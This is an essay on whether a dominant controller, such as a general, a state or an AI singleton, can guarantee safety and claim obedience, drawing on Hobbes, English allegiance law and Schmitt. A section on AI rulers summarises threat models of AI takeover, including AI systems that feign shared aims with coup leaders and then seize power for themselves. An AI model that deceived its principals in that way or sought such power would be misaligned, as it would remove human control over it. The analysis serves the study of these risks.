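# Whether a dominant controller can guarantee the safety it monopolises

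## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An old argument in political theory holds that people owe obedience to whoever protects them, and that only a power without rivals can protect them. Suppose five towns in a mountain valley have raided one another for a generation, and bandits from outside the valley have raided all five. A general arrives with an army, defeats each militia, collects every weapon and promises to keep the peace and protect everyone. The raids stop, and people plant orchards again. But nobody in the valley could remove the general if he broke his promise or turned out to be bad at the job.

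The general is a dominant controller, meaning an agent that no other agent in its domain can resist or replace. A state, a small group or an AI system could also fill that role. The case raises the questions of whether the townspeople owe such an agent obedience and whether they can count on the safety that only it can now provide.

### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for obedience starts from the need premise, which is that security is a precondition of almost everything else people want. An orchard takes years to bear fruit, and few people will plant one if they expect raiders to burn it. Many who reject the argument accept this premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises the view of the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that the first political question is how a state provides security, stability and the conditions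 for cooperation. He added that the state must also justify the way it provides them.

The monopoly premise is that only a power without rivals can supply security. The reasoning is that if there were two armies in the valley, each would have reason to fear the other, with the towns between them. The delivery premise is that this particular controller does supply security and will continue to do so. The duty premise is that people owe obedience to whoever supplies their security.

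| Step | Claim | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Need premise | Security is a precondition of almost everything else people want | Hobbes's argument from protection to obedience |
| Monopoly premise | Only a power without rivals can supply security | Why security is said to need a single unrivalled power; Whether divided power protects better |
| Duty premise | People owe obedience to whoever supplies their security | Whether being protected creates a duty to obey |
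| Delivery premise | The controller does supply security and will go on supplying it | Who protects subjects from their protector; Whether states can protect against widely available means of destruction; What changes when the protector is a singleton AI; What a guarantee of safety would require |
| Conclusion | People owe obedience to the dominant controller | What the arguments and evidence support |

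The duty and delivery premises are enough to yield the conclusion. If people owe obedience to whoever keeps them safe, and the general keeps them safe, they owe it to him. The need premise explains why security should matter so much more than, say, good roads. The monopoly premise explains why the towns should not keep a second army in reserve. Someone could therefore accept both need and monopoly and still deny that anyone owes the general anything, since submitting to him might be wise without being a duty.

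The delivery premise combines an observation that the raids have stopped with a prediction that they will not resume. Anyone in the valley can check the observation, but the prediction rests on the general's word, and if the monopoly premise is right, he must have no rival able to hold him to it. Theorists call this a commitment problem, meaning that it is hard to make a promise believable when nobody can enforce it against the person who made it. How serious the problem is depends partly on how strong a guarantee people want. The general might promise that no raid will ever succeed (an absolute guarantee), that raids will be rare (a probabilistic one), or that he will keep the peace for as long as the towns pay their taxes (a conditional one). Three years without raids are decent evidence that raids will be rare, but almost no evidence that none will ever succeed.

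### Force, authority and the right to rule

Political theorists mean more by a monopoly of force than holding all the guns. The standard definition comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1919), who wrote in *Politics as a Vocation* that a state is a community of people that "(successfully) claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" inside a territory. The monopoly is on the right to use force, since burglars and brawlers use force in every country. A nightclub bouncer or a householder fighting off an intruder has that right only as far as the state permits. "Successfully" excludes a government in exile, which makes the claim without success. By "legitimate" Weber meant only "considered to be legitimate" by the people ruled, whether their belief rests on long custom, devotion to a leader or trust in legal rules.

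Weber also defined the state by its characteristic means rather than its ends. A body could therefore meet his definition and protect nobody, so the claim that a state keeps people safe needs separate evidence.

Most political philosophers would call what Weber had in mind de facto authority, meaning effective rule that people generally obey, whether or not it is rightful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the obedience must come from a belief in the ruler's right to command, but it can be enough for some important group, such as the officials, to hold that belief. If the valley's magistrates and tax collectors think the general is entitled to govern, he has de facto authority even if the farmers obey out of habit or fear. If even his sergeants obey only for their pay, he has an army and a frightened population but not de facto authority, and his rule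 is probably less stable.

Philosophers call a government legitimate when its rule is rightful as well as effective. The everyday example is a government that has won a fair election under a constitution, though theorists disagree about whether legitimacy comes from the consent of the governed, fair procedures, good results or some mixture. Legitimacy is usually a weaker standard than justice. On John Rawls's view, for instance, an elected parliament could pass an unjust tax law and remain legitimate. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who gave the protection argument its best-known form, did not distinguish between effective and legitimate authority. If so, the general's right to rule was complete once the towns had submitted and the raids had stopped, but anyone who rejects Hobbes's view still has to ask what,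 if anything, made that rule rightful.

The sovereign is the person or body with final authority and final force in a political community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning of sovereignty as "supreme authority within a territory" and uses the example of the United States constitution, which is superior to the government of Pennsylvania. A police chief has authority but is not sovereign, because others rank above him. Supreme authority need not cover every matter. Many member states of the European Union are sovereign over their defence but not over their currency or trade. Sovereignty also has an outward side, because outsiders may not interfere and no higher authority stands over sovereigns. Hobbes therefore placed sovereigns, in their dealings with each other, in the state of nature, his term for the condition of people with no common power over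 them.

None of the terms so far implies that anyone ought to obey. Political obligation is a moral duty to obey a command because it comes from one's government. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* distinguishes it from prudent reasons to comply, such as avoiding punishment. A driver who slows down to a 55 mph speed limit for fear of a fine is being prudent. If she slows down because children are playing by the road, she has a moral reason that would hold even without the law. She has a political obligation only if the limit binds her morally because the government set it, even on an empty road with no police about.

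The distinction matters greatly in the valley, where the towns accepted the general's terms at gunpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) observes that few people now think agreement at the point of a sword creates a moral duty rather than a prudent reason to go along. A legal duty does not settle whether people have a moral duty either, since the law under a tyranny can require them to pay a tax even though they do no wrong by not paying. Philosophers also allow that a ruler may be justified in enforcing a rule that nobody has a duty to follow. The general might be right to confiscate rifles by force, and a farmer who hid one might still have breached no duty to him.

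Extending the argument from a valley to the whole world requires the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human mind. A singleton need not be monolithic, and its inhabitants might decide its goals by voting. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The general is not a singleton either, because other powers exist beyond the pass. Bostrom's definition requires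 that a singleton can protect its own position, but not that it keeps the people who live under it safe. He allowed that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

### What a protector guards against, and how it fails

People may want protection from one another, from outside powers and from the protector itself. In the valley, these threats are a feud between two families, the bandits beyond the pass, and soldiers who steal the harvest. Discussions of security tend to shift from one threat to another, which matters because the same remedy does not work for all of them. More soldiers may well put down a feud or keep out bandits, but they do nothing to stop soldiers from stealing and may make the stealing worse. Under a singleton, no outside power remains within reach, so its subjects have only each other and their ruler to fear, apart from natural disasters.

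A protector can also fail in different ways, any of which might leave the same town burnt. It may lack the capacity, as when one man with a torch slips past the sentries and no number of patrols would have caught him. It may lack the will, as when the general decides that the poorest town pays too little tax to be worth a garrison, or burns it himself to punish a late payment. Or it may make a mistake. The general wants to protect the town and has the troops to do it, but believes a false rumour and sends them to the wrong pass.

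The kind of failure matters in practice. The obvious remedy for weakness is more power, but greater power means more harm to everyone if the ruler later loses the will to protect them. Good intentions don't correct errors. A well-meaning ruler who has misread the situation may press on confidently, so he needs someone who can see the mistake, is willing to tell him and can make him stop. The towns can no longer stop him because they gave up their weapons.

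### People who rule through AI, and AI that rules

An AI "takeover" can mean either that people rule by means of an AI system or that an AI system itself rules. *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, includes both among the outcomes Anthropic would consider most catastrophic. It describes a global takeover either by AIs whose goals run contrary to humanity's or by a group of humans, including Anthropic or its employees, who use AI to seize power illegitimately.

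Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals mainly with human rulers. It starts from the premise that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse. Weber made a related point a century earlier, that a ruler needs a staff and keeps it loyal with pay and honour as well as with belief in his right to command. According to the report, AI systems that could replace those people and were loyal to a single leader would remove this dependence. One person could then seize a state, perhaps even an established democracy, and might hold it indefinitely. This would require AI systems much more capable than those of spring 2025, when the report appeared.

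Bostrom's superintelligent machine is the other sort of ruler, one that needs no human commander. It would itself be a singleton if no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom suggested that such a machine could stay almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, for example to guarantee security.

If the rulers are human, their subjects' safety depends on what those rulers want, and an AI system that obeys them perfectly offers no protection against them. If an AI system rules, safety depends on its actual goals, which may not be the ones its makers intended. Researchers call a system misaligned when the actual and intended goals differ. Progress in making AI systems do as they are told would therefore help with the danger of an AI that rules on its own account, but could make matters worse for people living under a human who commands one.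 For this reason, Forethought argues that the risk of a coup exists whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem.

One case can also turn into the other. Forethought describes a coup whose leaders rely on AI systems that only appear to share their aims. The coup succeeds for a while, until the systems take power for themselves. A ruler could also conceivably die and leave behind systems that keep pursuing his goals, with nobody alive to give them new orders. The cases differ in who would prevail if the commander and the system disagreed. As long as they agree, an outsider has little evidence of which case holds, and the commander may have no more until he gives an order that the system does not carry out.

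## Hobbes's argument from protection to obedience

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the victors in England's civil war executed the king. In its closing chapter, *A Review, and Conclusion*, he wrote that the disorders of the time had prompted the book and that his only aim was to show readers "the mutuall Relation between Protection and Obedience". He became the best-known defender of absolute government because he made the duty to obey almost unlimited, but some royalists accused him of encouraging rebellion because he let that duty lapse when protection failed.

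### Why people would want a sovereign

Hobbes begins the argument in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that people are roughly equal. He grants that some are stronger or quicker than others, but argues that the difference is too small to make anyone safe. A strong man still has to sleep, and two weaker men can join forces against him.

Hobbes named three causes of quarrel among people who are nearly equal. The first is competition, as when two families want the same field. The second is diffidence, which in the seventeenth century meant distrust. A farmer who fears an attack from his neighbour has a reason to attack first. The third is glory, which leads people to fight over slights or for the pleasure of having power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that only a minority need be driven by glory for quarrels to spread,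 because everyone else then has reason to attack them first.

The result is war, which Hobbes defined as a known readiness to fight, even when no fighting takes place. He compared it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. The five towns in the valley could therefore be at war during a year without a raid. Hobbes thought this condition left "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain", and no trade, arts or letters. This is his version of the need premise.

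Commentators still disagree about why people left to their own judgement would end up fighting. People may be too short-sighted to see where fighting leads. They may be reasoning well in a situation where striking first is each person's best move, but the result is a disaster for everyone. Or a few violent people may spoil a peace that the rest would have kept. The answer matters because the threat of punishment should deter a calculating attacker but may do little to stop an enraged one.

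### Laying down the right to everything

In chapter 14 Hobbes defined the right of nature as each person's liberty to use his own power to preserve his own life, by whatever means he judges best. This kind of right is only a freedom and puts nobody else under a duty, so two people can both have a right to the same well. Since almost anything might help someone stay alive, Hobbes concluded that in the state of nature everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body", and that nobody can be secure while this right lasts.

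Reason therefore recommends that people lay down this right if others will do so too, each keeping only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against him. *Resisting the Scaffold* (Sheridan 2011) explains that to lay down a right is to step out of someone's way. The other person gains no new right but no longer faces an obstacle.

Hobbes held that people cannot give up the right to resist an attack on their lives, even by the sovereign. They lay down rights for the sake of their own security, so no words of theirs can count as a promise not to resist. He also held that every obligation arises from some act of the person who has it, so his argument requires that subjects promise obedience as well as receive protection.

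### The covenant that creates a sovereign

Hobbes argued in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that promises alone give no security: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A covenant here is an agreement in which one party must trust the other to perform later. He also rejected some weaker remedies. A small band offers no safety, since a few extra recruits would give the enemy the advantage. A large crowd whose members each follow their own judgement is no safer, because they hinder one another. An alliance for a single war breaks up once the common enemy is gone.

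Hobbes's own remedy was for each person to agree with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, and to authorise everything they do, on condition that the others do the same. To authorise someone is to make his acts count as one's own. Sheridan cites a parallel that the historian Quentin Skinner had pointed out in Roman law, where an owner who appointed someone to run his shop had to answer for what that person did. But a shop owner can tell his manager what to buy, whereas Hobbes's subjects authorise the sovereign to decide what their safety requires.

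The sovereign promises nothing in this covenant. Hobbes argued in chapter 18 that the sovereign could not have made an agreement with the people as a body, because they were not one before the covenant. If he had made a separate agreement with each of them, any act that a subject later called a breach would have been the subject's own act. There would also be no judge of whether a breach had occurred, so the dispute would again be settled by force. On this view, a sovereign can act wickedly but cannot do his subjects an injustice, because injustice means breaking a covenant and he has made none with them.

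Hobbes's argument does not solve the commitment problem. Subjects promise one another to obey, and Hobbes avoids the need for a believable promise from the ruler by having him make none. The subjects' safety still depends on what the ruler then does.

### Why conquest also needs consent

Nobody in the valley met to choose the general, so his rule is the kind Hobbes discussed in chapter 20 of Leviathan, sovereignty acquired by force. Hobbes thought it differed from chosen sovereignty only in whom people fear. People who choose a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while the defeated submit to the man they fear. Hobbes gave both rulers the same rights. To those who held that promises made in fear are void, he replied that nobody in any commonwealth would then have a duty to obey.

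The reply does not account for who created the danger. A traveller lost in the snow might promise to pay a guide, and a traveller held over a cliff by a robber might promise to pay him. Both travellers are terrified, but only the robber created the danger he is offering to remove. Most people would hold the first traveller to her promise and release the second.

Hobbes held that a conqueror's right came from the promise of the defeated to obey in exchange for life and liberty, not from victory itself. In *A Review, and Conclusion* he described a man who dies in battle as overcome but not conquered. A captive in chains is not conquered either. He owes his captor nothing, and according to chapter 20 he may kill him without injustice. Only a person who has promised obedience, and whom the victor trusts to walk about freely, has become a subject. The farmers are therefore the general's prisoners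 while he keeps them in a stockade, and become his subjects when he sends them home on their word. Because his right rests on their promise, he does not need a just cause for his war. Hobbes thought that the beginnings of hardly any commonwealth could "in conscience be justified", and he advised conquerors not to demand approval of their past actions.

Hobbes held that the promise to obey can be silent, so someone who lives openly under a conqueror's protection has submitted to him. In chapter 20 he applied similar reasoning to infants, who owe obedience to whoever keeps them alive because everyone "is supposed to promise obedience" to a person with the power to save or destroy him. Infants have made no actual promise, so if a presumed one is enough, the duty to obey rests almost entirely on protection rather than consent. Some writers had defended the oath of loyalty that England's new republic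 imposed in 1650 on similar grounds.

### When the obligation lapses

In chapter 21 Hobbes wrote that subjects' obligation lasts "as long, and no longer, than the power lasteth" by which the sovereign can protect them. His reason, from chapter 14, is that people cannot give up the right to protect themselves when nobody else can do it, so their covenant never covered that situation. The obligation ends even if the sovereign did nothing wrong, for example if he fought bravely and lost.

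Hobbes worked through a series of cases, all in chapter 21 except the last, which comes from chapter 29.

| Case | Whom the person must obey |
|---|---|
| An enemy captures a subject and offers life and bodily liberty in return for submission | The captor, if the subject accepts |
| An enemy captures a subject and keeps him in chains | Nobody by covenant, and he may escape by any means |
| The sovereign banishes a subject | Not the old sovereign, for as long as the banishment lasts |
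| A subject travels abroad with permission | Still the old sovereign, as well as local law |
| A monarch gives up the throne for himself and his heirs, or dies with no known heir | Nobody |
| A monarch surrenders and becomes the victor's subject | The victor |
| An enemy holds the monarch prisoner, but he has not given up his right | The magistrates he had already appointed |
| The enemy wins a final victory and no army remains in the field | Nobody, until the person finds a new protector |

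The captive king cannot protect anyone himself, but his judges and garrisons still can, so obedience continues. It depends more on whether a working government protects the subject than on whether the ruler is personally free.

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that no one else's act can extinguish a monarch's right to rule, although his subjects' obligation to obey may end. A king who suffers a final defeat could therefore keep his right to rule even though no one has a duty to obey him. A defeated assembly loses even the right, because it no longer exists. Anyone who then finds a new protector must defend that protector for as long as they can, and may not plead later that they submitted only out of fear.

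The wording of chapter 21 fits a protector who lacks the capacity to protect. It doesn't fit a general as well if he has enough troops but will not send them, or sends them to the wrong pass. The Hobbes scholar Curran (2019), in *Hobbesian Sovereignty and the Rights of Subjects*, takes the condition to cover a sovereign who "cannot or will not" protect. If she is wrong, a dominant controller could neglect its subjects for decades without losing its claim to obedience, since nobody could defeat it and it would still have the power to protect them. Those subjects would have only their individual right to defend themselves.

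Banishment gives Curran some support, because a sovereign loses no power by banishing someone. But the exile has also left the sovereign's territory, and Hobbes held that anyone who enters another ruler's dominion comes under the laws there. Either fact could explain why the exile's old obligation ends.

### The condemned prisoner

Suppose a court sentences a man to hang, and he punches a guard on the way to the gallows. According to Hobbes, neither the court nor the prisoner has acted unjustly. The prisoner authorised the sovereign's acts, including this sentence, but Hobbes distinguished permission to kill from a promise to help: "by allowing him to kill me, I am not bound to kill myself". For the same reason, a suspect need not confess without an assurance of pardon. Hobbes cited as evidence that governments send armed men to take criminals to execution, even though the criminals have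 consented to the law.

The position is consistent because a right, for Hobbes, is a liberty that puts no duty on anyone else, so the prisoner may resist and the guard may still overpower him. Such a right gives very little to any prisoner, even an innocent one. Hobbes's example was Uriah, whose death the biblical King David arranged. In Hobbes's view, David broke the law of nature and so wronged God, but he did Uriah no injury, because Uriah had authorised his king's acts.

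Hobbes thought that the prisoner's brother may not rescue him, even if the prisoner is innocent, because a liberty to defend others against the sovereign would take away the sovereign's means of protecting everybody. But rebels who all face death may fight side by side, since each is defending his own life. If the sovereign offers them a pardon, a rebel who refuses it and keeps helping the others acts unlawfully.

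### The soldier ordered to die

Suppose a commander orders a soldier to hold a bridge that he will almost certainly die defending. The words of the covenant do not settle whether he must obey, because nobody promised in them to do dangerous work. For Hobbes, the answer depends on the purpose of having a sovereign. The soldier is free to refuse unless his refusal would defeat that purpose.

A man the state orders to fight may therefore send a capable substitute. If he runs away from fear, he acts dishonourably but not unjustly, though the sovereign still has the right to put him to death. A volunteer who has enlisted or taken pay can't use a timid nature as an excuse, and may not leave the battle without his captain's permission. When the defence of the commonwealth needs everyone able to bear arms, all of them must fight. Hobbes added a law of nature in *A Review, and Conclusion* that each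 person must do what he can to protect in war the authority that protects him in peace.

A soldier's duty to hold a bridge even if he will die there is probably the weakest part of Hobbes's derivation. Hobbes had argued that people give up rights only for their own security, but this soldier will not live to enjoy any. Hobbes answered that without such a duty the commonwealth would have been founded in vain. That gives the townspeople behind the bridge a good reason to want the soldier to stay, but it does not show why a man who submitted in order to stay alive owes them his death. Enlisting may create a separate obligation, but that would not apply to conscripts.

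### The town the sovereign cannot defend

Suppose an army from beyond the pass occupies the northernmost of the five towns while the general still holds the other four. According to *A Review, and Conclusion*, an ordinary subject may submit to an enemy once his means of life lie "within the Guards and Garrisons of the Enemy". The northern farmers may now submit, even though the general's government survives a few miles away. They become the invader's subjects only if they consent, but once they do, they are fully bound.

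Hobbes anticipated the charge that people who submit to an occupier are helping the enemy. He replied that people in occupied places already pay contributions to the occupier, which everyone accepts as unavoidable. He also argued that submitting helps the enemy less than holding out, because those who hold out lose all their property to him and those who submit lose only part.

The general's soldiers have a longer duty. They may not change sides while their army stays in the field and supplies them, because they still have what they were promised. When the supplies fail as well, they too may seek protection wherever they have most hope of finding it.

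The farmers ought to help defend the town while the enemy is still marching towards it, and they are free to submit once his garrison has taken control. Giving up too early would mean deserting their protector, but if they wait too long the enemy may no longer be offering terms.

### Bare life or a life worth living

How often obligation lapses depends partly on what protection means. In chapter 30, Hobbes made the sovereign responsible for the safety of the people. Curran stresses his next sentence, where he explained that safety means more than "a bare Preservation" and includes the other "Contentments of life" that people can acquire by lawful work without danger to the commonwealth. She adds that in chapter 15 he listed rights that people must keep: to govern their own bodies, to move freely, and to have air, water and whatever else they need to live, or to live well.

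*Leviathan No More* (Hallenbrook 2016) argues that, for Hobbes, the natural right that survives under government protects people's ability to live commodiously, meaning in reasonable comfort, as well as their lives. On this reading, rulers who violate that right cease to be sovereign, and their former subjects return to the state of nature, where each seeks protection as he judges best. Hallenbrook finds the same view in Hobbes's earlier political writing. He argues against what he describes as the prevailing interpretation, on which very little of a person's natural right survives. Sheridan, who holds that interpretation, limits the retained right to resisting death, wounds and imprisonment.

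The two readings differ if the general keeps every raider out but takes all of each year's harvest beyond what the farmers need to survive. Hallenbrook's reading seems to release the farmers from obedience. On the minimal reading, they must keep handing over the crops, however badly the general behaves. If he also forbade a sick farmer to take medicine, she could disobey on either reading, because Hobbes named food, air and medicine among the things that no sovereign can oblige a person to give up. "Bare life" is therefore slightly too narrow a name even for the minimal reading.

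There is good evidence for the broad reading's account of what a sovereign ought to provide, but less that obedience ends when he fails to provide it. In chapter 30, Hobbes grounds the sovereign's duty in the law of nature, and the case of Uriah shows that a ruler can break that law without releasing his subject from obedience or even wronging him. The condition in chapter 21 mentions the power to protect, not contentments. Curran and Hallenbrook infer a connection between the two chapters, which is reasonable because Hobbes used similar words in both, but he did not make that connection himself.

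### Who decides that protection has failed

Hobbes did not say who judges whether protection is adequate. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* he wrote that people's obedience follows protection "wheresoever a man seeth it", which suggests that each person decides. But in chapter 29 he listed the doctrine "That every private man is Judge of Good and Evill actions" among the diseases of a commonwealth, because people who believe it will obey only the commands they approve of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if subjects may each decide whether their protection is adequate, they seem never to have left the state of nature.

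Hobbes's contemporaries saw this at once. Bishop John Bramhall said *Leviathan* would be better titled the "Rebel's Catechism". The royalist Earl of Clarendon similarly worried that Hobbes let subjects withdraw their obedience just when their sovereign most needed help.

Sheridan replies that the right of self-defence is politically harmless because it excuses a frightened person who resists an immediate threat but gives nobody a right to judge the law. She argues that a soldier who flees in terror commits no injustice, but one who flees because he disagrees with the war breaks his covenant. She also points out that Hobbes did not include self-defence in his list of things that weaken a commonwealth. In her view, he treated self-preservation less as a political right than as a fact about human nature, since fear makes people unable to promise not to resist being killed.

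This argument is persuasive about the scaffold but less so about the undefended town. The farmers there have to judge whether their protector has lost control of the place and then choose whom to obey, rather than lash out in a panic. The sovereign cannot decide the question for them, because a ruler whose army has collapsed cannot give a binding ruling that it is intact. Hobbes therefore needed private judgement, at least in this extreme case.

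Curran accepts that consequence and gives up the reading of Hobbes as a thorough absolutist. She argues that subjects must judge because only they are guaranteed to care about their own interests. Susanne Sreedhar, another Hobbes scholar, holds that legitimate resistance would be rare and unthreatening in a well-functioning commonwealth. Curran grants this, but argues that in a badly functioning one, where the sovereign's laws harm whole groups of people, the sovereign could well fall if all of them may resist. Hallenbrook adds that people can act only on the world as they perceive it, and that for Hobbes every judgement depends on someone's appetites and aversions, so he had no impartial judge to appoint.

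Mansell (2023), in *Hobbesian resistance and the law of nature*, doubts that any such reading makes Hobbes's system consistent. Hobbes ranked the sovereign's judgement above the individual's while keeping principles from the natural law tradition, and Mansell argues that this makes Hobbes's account of resistance impossible to reconcile with his account of sovereignty. Curran also sees a tension. She suggests that Hobbes had conflicting fears of the chaos that follows weak government and of people losing the right to protect themselves.

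The force of Bramhall's charge against Hobbes depends on what protection includes. If it means military defence, neighbours who judge for themselves will usually agree on whether they have it, because they can all see whose soldiers hold the town. If it includes the contentments of life, two farmers in the same town might disagree in good faith about whether a heavy harvest tax has ended their duty to obey, and Hobbes expected such disagreements to end in civil war.

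## Whether being protected creates a duty to obey

Hobbes held that the duty to obey ends when protection ends. It does not follow that protection creates the duty, as the duty premise claims. A tenant may stop paying rent if her house burns down, but she owed the rent because she had signed a lease. A stranger who repaired her roof without asking could not charge her for it.

Suppose a government withdraws its soldiers from a river town of five thousand people, and looters start breaking into houses. A militia of three hundred seizes the town, drives the looters out and keeps the streets safe for a year. It orders everyone to stay indoors after ten at night and to hand over a tenth of what they produce. Marta, a baker, has slept better since the militia arrived, but she never invited it.

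The militia's rifles make it prudent for her to obey, but the duty premise holds only if she ought to obey its orders because it protects her. The militia in this case did not create the danger. If its own men had done the looting, it would resemble the protection rackets that the sociologist Charles Tilly compared states to.

### Allegiance in English law

English lawyers connected obedience with protection decades before *Leviathan*. In *Calvin's Case* (1608), judges had to decide whether Robert Calvin, a child born in Edinburgh, could sue two men over a house in Shoreditch. James I ruled both Scotland and England, but each kingdom kept its own laws. Sir Edward Coke reported the men's argument that the boy was an alien, born outside the king's English allegiance, and so could not sue over English land. The Lord Chancellor and twelve judges ruled that he was not an alien. Coke described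 allegiance as a double and reciprocal bond, in which the subject owes the king obedience and the king owes the subject protection.

Calvin was two years old and had neither asked for the king's protection nor promised anything in return. According to *Natural Law and Birthright Citizenship in Calvin's Case (1608)* (Price, 1997), allegiance came from birth within the king's dominion, and Coke thought the divine law of nature required this. The king therefore owed protection in exchange for allegiance, but protection did not create the allegiance.

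The law came closer to the duty premise in its treatment of foreigners. A foreigner living in England under the protection of the king and his laws owed allegiance and could commit treason, although he was not the king's subject, according to a text reproduced by Linguistic DNA, a research project on early English print. The text is probably Lord Chancellor Ellesmere's speech in the same case. The House of Lords relied on a similar principle in 1946 in the case of William Joyce, an American by birth who had broadcast Nazi propaganda to Britain. Joyce had obtained a British passport by lying about his nationality. The Lords ruled that he owed allegiance while he had the passport, because it entitled him to British protection, whether or not he meant to use that protection. But Joyce had applied for his passport and the foreigner had chosen to live in England, while Marta did nothing comparable.

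Commons (2024), in *‘Duplex and reciprocal’ obligation*, points out that the judgment in Calvin's Case left the meaning of protection ambiguous. It could mean safety that came from the monarch, or the rights that the law gave to subjects, which lawyers by then took to include life, property and fair access to the courts. A militia that keeps looters away but lets its officers take any house they like provides the first kind of protection but not the second. English people argued over the same ambiguity in the 1640s and 1680s, when they used the case to debate whether subjects could resist a king who overreached.

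The doctrine does little to help the militia, because Marta was born owing allegiance to the old government. A statute of 1495 came closer to what the militia needs. It declared that subjects had a duty to serve the king "for the time being" in his wars, and it protected them from charges of treason if a rival later took the throne. But the statute was written for a country with a king, and Parliament abolished the office in March 1649.

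### Obeying whoever holds power

The new republic soon demanded a promise of loyalty, known as the Engagement. According to McCarthy (2023), in *Hobbes and Ecclesiastical Politics in the Conjuncture of the English Revolution*, it was required of nearly every literate man in October 1649 and of every man over eighteen in January 1650. They had to promise to be "true and faithful" to a commonwealth without a king or House of Lords. Many had earlier sworn to defend the king's person and authority. Anyone who refused could no longer sue in the courts, the same penalty Calvin's opponents had sought for him by trying to prove he was an alien.

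Anthony Ascham, who wrote in support of the republic, argued in *Of the Confusions and Revolutions of Governments* (1649) that ordinary people cannot work out who has the right to a throne, since so many titles go back to an old conquest. He thought they could see who had full possession of power, and could lawfully obey that party to survive. The journalist Marchamont Nedham went further in *The Case of the Commonwealth of England, Stated* (1650), arguing that every government's title rests on force and that people who refuse to submit to a government have no claim to its protection. He added extracts from Hobbes to his second edition.

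Ascham mainly defended a permission to obey, which is easier to justify than a duty. If Marta had sworn loyalty to the old government, she could, on his argument, pay the militia's tax with a clear conscience. The argument would not show that she did wrong by hiding some flour. Nedham's argument comes closer to a duty, because it treats obedience as something owed in return for protection. But people can normally refuse an exchange, and Marta cannot decline the protection and keep her flour, because the patrols guard the whole street.

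The historian Quentin Skinner argued in the 1960s, and again in his 1972 essay *Conquest and Consent*, that *Leviathan* belongs with these pamphlets. On his account, Hobbes gave the most systematic argument that the power to protect is enough to create a duty to obey. Many other defenders of the Engagement had appealed to Providence, or to St Paul's instruction to obey the powers that be, but Hobbes argued from human nature. In *Six Lessons* (1656), Hobbes boasted that his book had "framed the minds of a thousand gentlemen to a conscientious obedience to present government". He wrote this while living under that government, so the boast is better evidence of how he wanted its supporters to see the book than of what he argued in it.

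Skinner later modified his position. Collins (2009), in *Quentin Skinner's Hobbes and the Neo-Republican Project*, credits Kinch Hoekstra with tracing the changes in a 2004 chapter, *The De Facto Turn in Hobbes's Political Philosophy*. Hoekstra also offered a correction, arguing that Hobbes thought a right to rule required consent and not just power. On this reading, Hobbes was willing to presume the consent of anyone who lived under a power able to protect them.

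The correction matters if Marta publicly rejects the militia's rule. Her rejection changes nothing if power alone creates her duty to obey, but if presumed consent creates it, she has given everyone good reason to stop presuming that she consents. She then owes the militia no obedience. On Hobbes's principles, however, she is also back in the state of nature with it, and it may treat her as an enemy.

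### Duties that come from agreement

On the consent reading, people agree to obey in the hope of being protected, and their agreement creates the duty. A year of safe streets gives Marta a reason to agree, but until she does, the militia has no more claim on her than the stranger who mended the roof.

Very few people have ever agreed to obey their government. John Locke tried to solve this problem in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) by arguing that people consent tacitly when they own land in a country, or even when they travel freely on its roads. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to escape the captain's authority. Marta could leave the town, but she would lose her ovens,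 her customers and probably her house, so her staying is weak evidence that she accepts the militia.

An uninvited militia that patrols a town could ask a resident to sign a register, but if it expels everyone who refuses, her signature does little to show that she consents. Hobbes would have counted it as consent, since he thought promises made in fear were binding, but most later defenders of consent would not. They would give more weight to a vote that the militia had promised to respect, with the old town council ready to take over the patrols if the militia lost. On their view, an uninvited protector can acquire a right to obedience, but only by offering people a way to refuse. A dominant controller would struggle to make that offer believable, because nobody could force it to leave if it lost the vote.

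### Schmitt's "I protect, therefore I oblige"

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, left consent almost entirely out of the argument. In *The Concept of the Political* he called *protego ergo obligo*, or "I protect, therefore I oblige", the *cogito ergo sum* of the state. He meant that it was as basic to the state as "I think, therefore I am" was to Descartes's philosophy.

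According to Stanton's *Hobbes and Schmitt* (2011), Schmitt reasoned that somebody has to decide who threatens the group and whether the ordinary laws are enough to deal with them. Whoever makes this decision takes responsibility for everyone's life, and can therefore claim their unconditional obedience. Schmitt also thought that if a party within a state protects its members better than the state does, they know to obey the party. On this view, the old government stopped being the state in Marta's town when its soldiers left. The militia took its place, and she must obey it in everything until it too fails to protect her.

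Critics object that Schmitt treated a necessary condition of rule as a justification for it. A surgeon must be sober to operate on you, but it is your consent that entitles her to operate. Similarly, Hobbes made protection a condition of obedience, while a promise created the duty. Cvijanović, in *The Limits of the Political*, argues that Schmitt dropped Hobbes's account of how subjects authorise their ruler. In Schmitt's version, frightened people submit to the strongest power, and its strength alone gives it the right to rule. Cvijanović adds that unconditional obedience conflicts with the right of self-preservation, which Hobbes thought nobody could give up, and that Schmitt reduced protection to physical survival.

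The objection succeeds against Schmitt's argument, but it overstates the difference between Hobbes and Schmitt. Hobbes presumed a promise so readily that the promise often adds very little to his own theory.

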